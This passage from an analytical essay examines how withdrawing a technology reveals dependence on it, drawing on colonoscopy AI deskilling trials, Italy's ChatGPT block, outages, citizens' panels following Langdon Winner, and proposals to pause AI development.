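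One possible explanation is that the patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then had more room for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 before to 1,382 after. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as tends to happen after an unusually good period. Budzyń and colleagues discuss all of this, and they also read the 25.3 percent differently. They think AI may have looked better than it was in earlier trials because doctors had become worse at working without it.

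The finding spread more widely than a single study warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills and found only this study.

### A Norwegian trial, step by step

A trial published in June 2026 came closer to what Winner's method requires, because it followed the same people before they had a tool, while they used it and after they lost it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after it was removed. The outcome was the share of examinations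 in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but not the experienced ones. Before AI, the inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 216 examinations and none in 462, for odds of 0.47. With AI, they found a polyp in 257 and none in 394, for odds of 0.65, about 1.4 times as high. After adjustment for differences between patients, this *odds ratio* was 1.43, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.84. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no change.

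After the removal, the inexperienced doctors almost certainly kept less than half of what they had gained. A comparison of each doctor with his or her own earlier record gave an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no change. Their overall rate of 36.3 percent makes it look as if they had kept more than half.

The discrepancy arises because the doctors' shares of the work changed. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed 299 of the 678 examinations in the period before AI, but only 56 of the 476 after its removal. A calculation from each doctor's figures shows that the group's rate would have risen to 35.8 percent even if all seven had kept exactly the rate they started with, because the better performers did a larger share of the examinations. Anyone comparing averages from a trial in a school or an office could make the same mistake.

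So the doctors seem to have been about as good after the software as before it. But the confidence interval for the inexperienced group runs from 0.79 to 1.34, which from a starting point of 31.9 percent means anything between a fall to about 27 percent and a rise to about 38. A loss of five points, almost as large as the Polish one, is therefore still possible. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from about 23 to 31 percent.

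The trial is also hard to interpret because the inexperienced doctors' examinations after AI was removed came on average 17 months later than their examinations before AI, and a young doctor ought to improve in that time. If these doctors did not improve, AI may have prevented some of the progress they would otherwise have made. Only a comparison with a group that spent the same months without AI could show whether it did, and the trial had no such group.

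Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had lost it permanently. Perhaps doctors relax when they expect the software to return tomorrow, and recover their concentration once they know it won't. The two teams also used different software and counted different things, so this is a guess, though Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both papers, is well placed to make it. If it is right, removing a technology for a longer period would come closer to measuring what people can do without it than testing them on scattered days, which would measure how well they cope with interruptions.

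### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In these studies, researchers or hospitals decided who would lose a tool. By contrast, on 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced a nationwide block on ChatGPT. It held that the service had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Economists treated the block, which lasted from 1 to 28 April, as an experiment.

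Studies of Italy's ChatGPT block used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' activity with the change in other countries over the same days. If both groups had been moving together beforehand, a sudden gap probably comes from the block. An early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed the hourly output of more than 8,000 users. Italians and foreigners had worked in almost the same pattern on the weekdays before the block. In the first two working days of the block, Italian output fell by about half, and then it recovered. The block had almost no effect on activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, which strengthens the case that the loss of ChatGPT caused the fall.

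Output may have recovered because people found ways around the block. Searches for tools that bypass censorship rose in Italy at the same time. If so, the lost output reflects how long programmers took to get their tool back, and is little evidence of how they would have worked without it.

Two later analyses of the same event reached different results. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity among Italian open-source developers fell by 6.4 percent over the whole period of the block and returned to its earlier level once the block was lifted. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, found that experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code for a short time after they lost ChatGPT. The less experienced programmers may have been spending time on bad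 suggestions, but the data cannot confirm that.

These figures are compatible, because a sharp drop over two days can average out to a small one over a month, and the studies measured different things in different groups. None of them measures dependence on AI in general, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the block. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few companies can have built much around it, though some Italian developers complained online that it was already "an essential part of [their] daily routine". A block today would affect people who have had years to rearrange their work around it.

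### Outages

When a service fails without warning, nobody has time to prepare or find a substitute. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) relies on this to study the American stock market during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell while the service was down, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, probably because some investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of the news and waited until it came back. Such an outage can reveal a use that nobody had announced, but it can't show that investors needed ChatGPT, because most of them could wait a few hours.

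The outages in the United States in November 2026 were much bigger, and are known mainly from early press reports. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly a day. According to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), Microsoft blamed a software bug dating from July, traffic it had rerouted from another service, and a temporary shortage of server capacity. More than 80 percent of the servers in the affected part of its network stopped responding. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the failure also broke connectors feeding the AI services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Winner wanted to uncover this sort of link, but the report does not specify what users of those services could no longer do.

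The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country for about four and a half hours. IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down* reports the agency's preliminary explanation that excessive data had flooded old telecommunications equipment, which was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators named two possible sources, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor was working on a new router. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. If this explanation is correct, a fault at one or two remote sites was enough to stop departures nationwide.

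An outage can also show where a system has a backup. The National Security Agency's classified internal network went down on 17 November, but officials told CNN that other secure systems could still carry urgent intelligence to the president, according to IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026). These failures were not shown to be connected, and IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* found that none of the nine organisations that had confirmed a fault blamed hackers.

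The lessons from that week were much more about routers, servers and software than about the routines and dealings between people that Winner also wanted to study.

### One person's withdrawal and everyone's

In the Facebook and smartphone experiments, participants gave up something that their friends kept. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied more than a thousand American college students who used TikTok or Instagram and showed how much friends' continued use can matter.

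The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual reasoning, the apps are worth at least that much to their users. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include the other students at their university. The average student was willing to pay $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have everyone leave, including themselves. Real money could depend on the answers, so students had a reason to be honest.

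The two sets of answers are consistent if students use the apps partly to avoid being left out. A student who quits alone misses jokes, invitations and gossip, but there is much less to miss if everyone quits. The paper calls this a *collective trap*, a market in which people buy or use a product because others do, although many of them would prefer that it did not exist.

The result supports Winner's preference for group agreements more firmly than his own argument did. Individual withdrawal, as in his classroom exercise, can make a social technology look more valuable than it is, and can even make a harmful one appear beneficial. It is harder to say how this affects the Facebook experiments. Participants might have been happier still if their friends had left too, or less happy if the group had lost its only way of arranging to meet.

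Students named these prices in advance, so the figures reflect how they expected a campus without the apps to be. To learn whether they were right, researchers would have to switch off the apps for a whole campus and ask again afterwards. The argument also applies only to technologies whose value depends on who else has them. It doesn't apply to the software the Norwegian doctors used, because a doctor who gives it up doesn't find more polyps when a colleague gives it up too.

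Adrian Ward, who co-authored the smartphone trial, suggested to the McCombs School of Business for *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that employers could offer their staff a block on mobile internet and let them vote on it. He thought staff might accept because many people think they use their phones too much. A vote would at least let people give up mobile internet together. But three-quarters of the volunteers in his trial failed to complete the two weeks they had signed up for, so a majority in favour would not guarantee that the block lasted.

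### The Amish

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America who live largely by farming and small trades, routinely make decisions of this kind together. Each church district has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which its members review regularly. Their practice is closer to accepting a technology provisionally than to the outright rejection often attributed to them.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who visited several Amish communities, describes in *Amish Hackers* (2009) how they test new devices. A member who wants to try one asks his bishop. The bishop may agree, on condition that he is ready to give it up if the community decides that it is not helping him or is hurting others. His family, neighbours and church leaders then watch how it affects him and them.

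The telephone is the best-known example. According to Diane Zimmerman Umble's history *Holding the Line* (1996), some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s, and the church ruled against home telephones in about 1910. Telephones in the house encouraged gossip and replaced visits. But members still needed to call a doctor or a supplier, so in later decades many communities accepted shared telephones in small sheds away from the house. They had tried the device, removed it and brought it back in a form that suited their purposes, which is the sequence Winner recommended.

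The Amish also avoid the problem of the town that bans cars after its corner shops have gone, because a district usually decides while the old arrangements still exist. Giving up a telephone is easy if neighbours never stopped visiting each other. However, the community has to watch each device from the start, when it has had few effects to observe.

The Amish example is hard to copy. Adults promise at baptism to obey the church, and friends and relatives can shun a member who openly defies it, so giving up a device is not always voluntary in the way Winner wanted. The Amish also know that they are protecting a close religious community, while Winner thought most modern people lacked such a clear aim. They also live among neighbours who own cars and can drive them to hospital. Their practice is evidence that a group with shared aims can test a technology and refuse it, but without a comparison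 group, nobody can tell how much better or worse off they are for it.

### Choosing a design

No single test can detect every kind of dependence on a technology. A person may miss the technology, be unable to work without it, be left out by others who have it, or rely on it without knowing.

| How people lost the technology | What it can show about dependence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
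| Individuals gave it up, by lot | Whether they miss it, and whether they value it less afterwards | How those who refuse or drop out would fare, or what happens when everyone stops |
| Researchers or hospitals removed an AI tool | Whether people can do the task unaided | Whether the tool caused a change, unless a similar group never had it |
| A government blocked it | The effect on many people in their ordinary work | Life without it, if they can get around the block |
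| It broke down | Hidden links and missing back-ups | How people would adapt, given time |
| A community tried it and decided together | On what terms the group wants it | How the same people would have lived had they decided otherwise |

The table leaves out pauses in which a company stops training a new model, because users keep the models they already have. None of the studies tested Winner's proposal for reformers, which was to deliberately disconnect a crucial link in a working organisation, give its members time to adapt, and then ask them what they wanted to reconnect.

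The Polish clinics came closest, with software that switched off on certain days. A hospital could keep a few such days permanently, choose them at random, and learn each year whether its doctors could still work without the software. It would need a record of their performance from before the software arrived to tell a lost skill from one they never had. Doctors might also miss a growth on those days that the software would have caught, so the hospital would need to decide whether the knowledge justified that risk and whether to let patients choose another day.

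## Winner's case for public deliberation, and how it has fared

Whoever switches off a technology is usually deciding for other people too, as a hospital would be for its patients. Winner thought the people affected should take part in such decisions, and later in life this became his main practical proposal. He had already made it in *Autonomous Technology*, but expected little from it then.

Participation was second on the book's list of predictable recommendations. Winner compared the consent people usually give to technical decisions with the consent they give to eucalyptus trees growing in Australia. His precedents for participation ranged from the Paris Communes of 1793 and 1871 to workers of his own day who were trying to run their own factories. Yet he wrote that his recommendations had utopian overtones and were "less than compelling."

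One of his reasons was that there was no method for finding a different path. By 2003, when he recommended citizens' panels to Congress, others had at least worked out a procedure for public deliberation and tried it many times, which probably explains some of his change of emphasis.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on new technology. Winner (2021) recounts its history in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, his 2020 Bernal Prize lecture. The idea came from 1969 reports by the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering, which argued that someone should study the social effects of new technologies and perhaps steer them. With a small staff, the OTA produced hundreds of studies on subjects such as energy, transport and computing.

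Winner found the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) exciting but too technocratic. He and others urged the agency to include ordinary citizens in its research and debates, with little success. He thought its legal role as an adviser to Congress limited what it could become. Winner was also a member of the Loka Institute, founded by Richard Sclove, a political scientist trained in nuclear engineering. The institute tried to supplement the OTA with independent forums for citizens.

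Winner attended a couple of the agency's meetings and recalled that at one of them, nobody was there simply as a member of the public. Academics and think-tank experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables and spent the day discussing the privacy of data held in government and corporate computers. Around them sat observers, many from companies with a financial interest in the subject. As he recalled, the observers thought technology assessment was fine as long as Congress did not interfere with business plans.

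Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election, and in 1995 they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Winner blamed the belief, dominant since the Reagan years, that markets should decide which technologies succeed. He conceded that the agency was never especially consequential, but he thought Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, and his supporters wanted to get rid of the idea it suggested, that the public might one day have a say in technology. Winner also called the closure a precursor of the American government's failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, which seems a strong claim to make about one small agency.

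The political scientist Bruce Bimber gives a more mundane account in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Republicans had promised to shrink the government and wanted to begin with Congress's own budget, and the OTA was easy to cut because few members depended on it. Sclove adds in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that OTA reports typically took two years, which some members of Congress thought was too slow to help them legislate.

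Both explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for anyone who wants to revive the OTA. Winner's implies that including citizens would have alarmed the OTA's enemies even more, while Bimber's implies that citizens might have saved it, because people in every district would have noticed when it closed.

Winner's 2020 proposal would have supplied such people. He wanted the Democratic Party to revive the OTA and add a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. Members, perhaps chosen at random, would do research and organise public debates about present and future technology. With 15 members each, the councils would involve 6,525 people. He did not say what the councils would cost or what Congress would have to do with their conclusions.

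Winner wanted debate to start early because he thought critics usually arrive too late. His example was Shoshana Zuboff, who spent more than a decade studying the digital companies she denounced in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). He imagined her driving through Boston years earlier in a truck with loudspeakers, telling people to rise up. The joke is a little unfair, since she needed some of those years to find out what the companies were doing.

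In a postscript dated July 2021, Winner wrote that his hopes for such a revival seemed more remote than ever. The Democrats had won the presidency, but he thought that conspiracy theories spread through social media had made ordinary political bargaining impossible. By 2010, Sclove had already counted numerous failed attempts to restore the OTA. Congress had instead asked the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, to carry out technology assessments permanently, using experts.

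### How a Danish consensus conference works

A *consensus conference* is a citizens' panel that questions experts in public and then writes a report its members can all accept. The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament set up in the 1980s, developed the method. It works roughly as follows.

1. The board picks a subject on which politicians will soon have to decide, and appoints a committee to check that the process is balanced.
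2. It invites lay people to apply, and from the applicants it chooses about 15 who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and region. It leaves out anyone with a professional stake in the subject.
3. The panel reads a background paper and meets for two weekends with a facilitator. The members draft the questions they want answered and have a say in which experts will answer them.
4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts give their answers and the panel cross-examines them in front of an audience.
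5. The panel withdraws to write its report. The experts may then correct errors of fact, but they may not touch the conclusions.
6. The members present the report in public, and the board brings it to the attention of parliament and the press.

A sponsor chooses the subject, but the lay members write the questions, which makes it harder for the sponsor to settle the answer in advance. The members don't have to be experts because they can call expert witnesses, and the check for factual errors should catch the worst misunderstandings. They still need to hear a fair range of experts, so the choice of witnesses matters a great deal.

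The best evidence that such panels can affect policy comes from Denmark. In a 1996 article, *Town Meetings on Technology*, Sclove credited conferences of the late 1980s with influencing several decisions by the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology programme, and banned the irradiation of food except for dry spices. Two of these decisions refused a technology, at least for a time, which suggests that deliberation can lead to a halt, but parliament might have decided the same way without the panels. A panel's advice is also most likely to look influential when it matches what politicians already wanted.

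Winner guessed that technology assessment had survived in Europe because social democracies give citizens a larger part in public affairs. Sclove counted a dozen parliamentary agencies in Europe by 2010, which fits that guess. Denmark, which invented the method, fits less well. Its government, then led by Social Democrats, withdrew the board's regular public funding, and since 2012 the board has operated as a non-profit foundation.

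### Winner's testimony to Congress

On 9 April 2003, Winner was one of four witnesses at a House Committee on Science hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). The committee was considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and asked him how to build the study of social and ethical concerns into that research.

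Winner told the committee that the promoters of a new technology, who stand to gain most in the short run, speak first and loudest. He said they often call the change inevitable, in effect telling everyone else that it is too late to take part. He quoted the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds--Industry Applies--Man Conforms." The next witness, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes advanced nanotechnology, made a similar claim when she said she did not think developing it was optional, because so many countries and companies were already pursuing it.

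Much of Winner's case appealed to the interests of the people funding the research. He argued that the planners of American nuclear power had avoided public discussion of costs, safety and waste, and lost support when these problems came out in the 1970s and 1980s. He also cited European countries' refusal to buy genetically modified food from the United States. In his view, a technology needs a broad coalition behind it, and people excluded early on may later refuse to support it.

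This argument is persuasive to a committee about to spend billions of dollars, but it makes the panels vulnerable to a sponsor who wants only acceptance. The chemist Vicki Colvin, who ran a research centre at Rice University and also testified, described public acceptance as a possible roadblock to commercial nanotechnology. Someone who sees the public that way may judge a panel by whether it produces acceptance. Winner wanted rejection to be possible. He asked the committee whether it was wise to experiment with applications whose effects nobody could reverse, and he held that technologies with reversible effects are generally better.

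He also warned against leaving the matter to professional ethicists, joking about a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act." He said that specialists who study the ethics of a new field tend to drift towards comfortable questions, and that bioethicists rarely say no. He proposed small panels of ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, selected much as courts select juries. The panels would read documents, hear from researchers and people with opposing views, deliberate, and write advisory reports. He suggested starting with whether military uses of nanotechnology would make Americans safer, and whether its industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs.

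Members of Winner's panels would be chosen much as jurors are, but they would have less power. A jury's verdict usually settles whether a defendant is guilty, while the panels would only give advice, which Congress could ignore.

### From testimony to law

Winner's proposal for citizens' panels did better than he expected. *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), a post on his blog Technopolis, describes how the House debated two versions of the proposal on 7 May and adopted the Republican one. He told the newsletter NetFuture (2003) that this happened "much to everybody's surprise." He later blamed the Republicans for closing the OTA, so it is surprising that they wrote citizens' panels into a bill eight years after the closure.

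The proposal was then nearly dropped. In a later post on Technopolis, Winner wrote that critics had claimed, mistakenly in his view, that earlier attempts at citizen participation had not worked. During the summer he heard that the Senate had cut the language, but the final bill Congress passed in November included some of it. President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Public Law 108-153, on 3 December.

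The act calls for regular public discussions "through mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate." The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office must convene them, and the council that oversees the programme must consider any resulting recommendations. The same paragraph lists concerns that the programme should consider while the technology develops, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity.

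Winner believed that the reference to citizens' panels was something of a first in American lawmaking. It is less clear how much credit he deserves, because the Loka Institute had been arguing for such panels for years and the National Science Foundation was already funding experiments with them. But he very likely helped, since the House adopted the idea within a month of his testimony.

The words "such as" and "as appropriate" allowed officials to hold educational events without ever convening a panel. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and reserved none of it for panels. A duty to take advice into consideration is also easy to meet, since an official can read a report, disagree and carry on. Winner also feared that officials would consult experts and interest groups and call it participation. Sclove had pointed out to him that the National Institutes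 of Health already held what it called consensus conferences, which were nothing like the open Danish meetings.

The provision was at least still in the act as amended to the end of 2022 (U.S. Congress, 2023).

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The largest exercise to follow from the law was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in March 2008 on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. A centre at Arizona State University ran it with money from the National Science Foundation. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe how they and their colleagues adapted the Danish method to a country as large as the United States.

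Universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California each recruited a panel through newspaper and internet advertisements. Participants received a 61-page background document, which a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology helped review. They met in their own cities for a weekend, joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write their reports. Each participant received $500. Seventy-four of the 86 participants completed the process.

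The organisers wanted panels that resembled the country, and they came close on sex and race but less so on politics and education. Republicans made up 9 percent of panellists and 27 percent of Americans, while people who had been to graduate school made up 31 percent of panellists and 9 percent of Americans. People who volunteer for weeks of discussion about technology are probably also unusual in ways a questionnaire would not measure. The scenarios the panellists read were strange enough to put some people off. One described a brain implant that loads information into its owner during sleep, and another described a system that searches sewage for the DNA of particular individuals.

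All six panels doubted that regulation was adequate, and all six wanted better public information, including more panels like their own. Five wanted money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, and five wanted public and private investment to continue. Hamlett and colleagues list no recommendation for a halt, though three panels wanted to protect each person's right to refuse an enhancement.

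Questionnaires from before and after the forum suggest that panellists formed opinions without becoming hostile to the technology.

| Panellists' view of the technologies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Worried | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful | 98% | 98% |

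Among panellists with an opinion, the share who thought the technology's benefits exceeded its risks slipped from 51 to 47 percent, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 13 to 29 percent. These figures are rough because they are based on so few people. The share of all panellists who thought the benefits were greater doubled, but more than half had no opinion at the start. Support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale.

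The results are fairly reassuring about lay people's ability to learn. On six factual questions, the average number of correct answers rose from 4 to 5.3. Hamlett and colleagues also checked whether people had signed reports they privately disliked, a danger whenever a group has to agree. About 90 percent said their group's report reflected their own preferences. A six-question test cannot show that anyone is ready to design a regulation, but the panels' job was to say what they cared about and what they wanted officials to protect.

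Some panellists were less happy with the process. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) draws on observation of the panel in Madison, Wisconsin, and interviews with its 14 members. Most thought the face-to-face meetings went well, but they were highly critical of the online sessions. When a woman from the Arizona panel asked what would happen if pollution reached land where Native Americans grow traditional medicines, others took up the subject. A moderator asked whether the environment wasn't "a bit off the topic of human enhancement." The Arizona panellist eventually gave up trying to explain.

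The sponsors' framing influenced the panels. The background document barely mentioned environmental and health risks, and one Madison panellist told interviewers that she had accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were taking care of safety until she read about it herself and became more cautious. But three of the six panels still included environmental concerns in their final reports, which they wrote themselves and could use to restore what the moderators had set aside.

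Panellists also complained that the material was too futuristic, and a moderator replied that most of the technologies did not exist yet. This is a difficulty for Winner's wish to involve the public early, and the British scholar David Collingridge had described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. A panel that meets early has to reason about brain implants that nobody has used yet. A trial withdrawal of the kind Winner proposed in 1977 gives people experience to reason from, but only once a technology is in use.

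### What the forum changed

The forum seems to have had very little effect on policy. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, notes that the forum had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions, although recruiters had told participants they would produce recommendations for policymakers. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, records that a group of American policymakers received the final report. Neither account identifies a decision that changed because of the forum.

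After the forum, participants felt more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes. Most of the Madison panellists doubted, or were unsure, that their report would have a significant impact, and nearly all knew they were part of a research project. One jokingly asked whether it was like Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiments. If people learn from taking part that their views are ignored, a panel could weaken the democratic confidence that Winner hoped it would build.

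Researchers have run most American panels. Sclove counted at least 16 by 2010, run by universities and non-profit organisations. CSPO (2022), a science policy centre at Arizona State University, reported on four public forums about human genome editing, which it held with partners and with support from the National Institutes of Health. The organisers planned to use the results to inform policy, but policymakers were again free to ignore them.

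Lay people have sometimes had more direct influence over a technology. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed DNA research for the city council in the 1970s, and Austrians voted in a 1978 referendum against opening a finished nuclear power plant. In both cases an authority had a decision to make and had arranged beforehand to hear from the public, whereas nobody was waiting for the 2008 forum's answer.

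A government could fix this without giving a panel of 15 unelected people the power to make law. It could promise to publish a written answer to each recommendation by a certain date, with reasons for any it rejects, or it could delay a decision until the panel reports.

### Panels on artificial intelligence

Governments and companies have since asked lay people about AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 residents, chosen by lot, for three weekends to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. They broadly accepted AI as a useful tool but wanted people to stay in control of it and the public to learn more about it.

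A government convened the Belgian panel, whereas the American forum was a university project with a federal research grant. But the Belgian panel's first weekend came about two months after European negotiators reached political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The law's main terms were already settled, though the panel could still hope to influence how officials applied it or what they did next.

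Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab took a different approach in October 2024, when they held a *deliberative poll* on *AI agents*, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. Nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part. In a deliberative poll, participants discuss a subject in small groups and put questions to experts, but they don't write a report. The organisers ask them the same survey questions before and after the discussions, and treat the later answers as the public's considered opinion.

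Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided users know about this and can control it. They also preferred agents adapted to their region or culture over a standard version. Stanford followed this with a forum on AI agents in 2025. Several other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were among its partners.

A company can act on such results faster than a parliament because it can change its own product. But the company also picks the subject and decides which results to use. When it asks how an agent should remember conversations, it assumes that it will build the agent, and participants who would rather it didn't have no way to record that in the result. Winner objected to this order of decisions, in which people debate how to use a technology after someone else has decided whether to have it. Deliberative polls are especially prone to this problem because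 the organisers write the questions, whereas Danish panels write their own.

So we can't learn from either exercise what an informed public would think of a halt to AI development. A panel could consider one, and both of the questions Winner suggested for nanotechnology, about military safety and jobs, would suit AI almost unchanged. The members would hear experts disagree about how dangerous future models will be, and they could not settle that dispute themselves. But they could say how much risk they would accept for which benefits, and whom they would trust to decide when a halt should end. Those are value judgements, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

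Speed would be a bigger problem. Sclove estimates that participatory methods take two to twelve months. That is much quicker than the OTA, but long enough for developers to release a new generation of models while a panel is still discussing the last. A panel asked about one model would often report too late. It would be more useful to ask its members in advance what evidence of danger should stop work on any model, and what would have to be true before it resumed.

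## What the proposals to pause AI ask for

People who propose halting AI think the evidence for a halt is already sufficient, so they have seldom waited for a citizens' panel to say what evidence should stop work. They agree much less about which activity should stop, who would have to stop, what would end the halt, how outsiders would check compliance, and how to use the time.

### The 2023 letter

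The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance.

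The signatories did not say how to measure a model's power, so a laboratory could have argued that its next model was not covered. They also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. And because the pause could end after six months, laboratories could have resumed then without writing any rules.

No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the open letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a different approach that amounted to pacing AI development. The leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could audit the largest projects.

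Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he questions what developers would have done with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very effectively. He thinks using them to study *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about research, but the signatories mainly wanted rules and auditors, and nobody needed a more capable model to start on those. Work done in 2023 on how to inspect a data centre, for example, would have been useful in 2026.

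### A prohibition and a draft treaty

A much shorter statement followed in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every intellectual task. They would lift the ban only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, writes that the statement's supporters include Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders. He wants the British government to lead the search for an international agreement.

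The statement includes a condition for resuming development, which the 2023 letter lacked, but it does not specify who decides whether that condition has been met. A few stubborn scientists could block a consensus for decades, or a company could announce one when it suited the company. The prohibition is also hard to enforce because it bans a result, and developers do not know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. An enforceable rule has to restrict an earlier step that inspectors can observe.

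Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, drafted a treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model. The limit would be 10²⁴ operations, and developers could exceed 10²² only under monitoring. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty would forbid repeating even that training run, which is now several years old. People could continue to use existing models.

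The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022, to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them would therefore need about two years at full speed, which chips rarely reach, to perform 10²⁴ operations.

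Better training methods would undermine any such ceiling, because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. The drafters would therefore prohibit some research as well. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse the controls. They think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than any of this.

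### Changing the chips

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium enforced through hardware. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) outlines a "hardwired" pause that he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run models that are already trained, for example to answer a user's question. The new chips would run only approved models, so a thief or smuggler could not use them to build a better model.

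Today's AI chips can both train and run models, so someone has to keep checking what they are being used for. Chips that run only approved models would leave inspectors with less to watch. But the chips would need some way to recognise those models, perhaps a digital signature, and whoever controls the approvals would decide which AI everyone else may use. Governments would also have to deal with the chips already in use.

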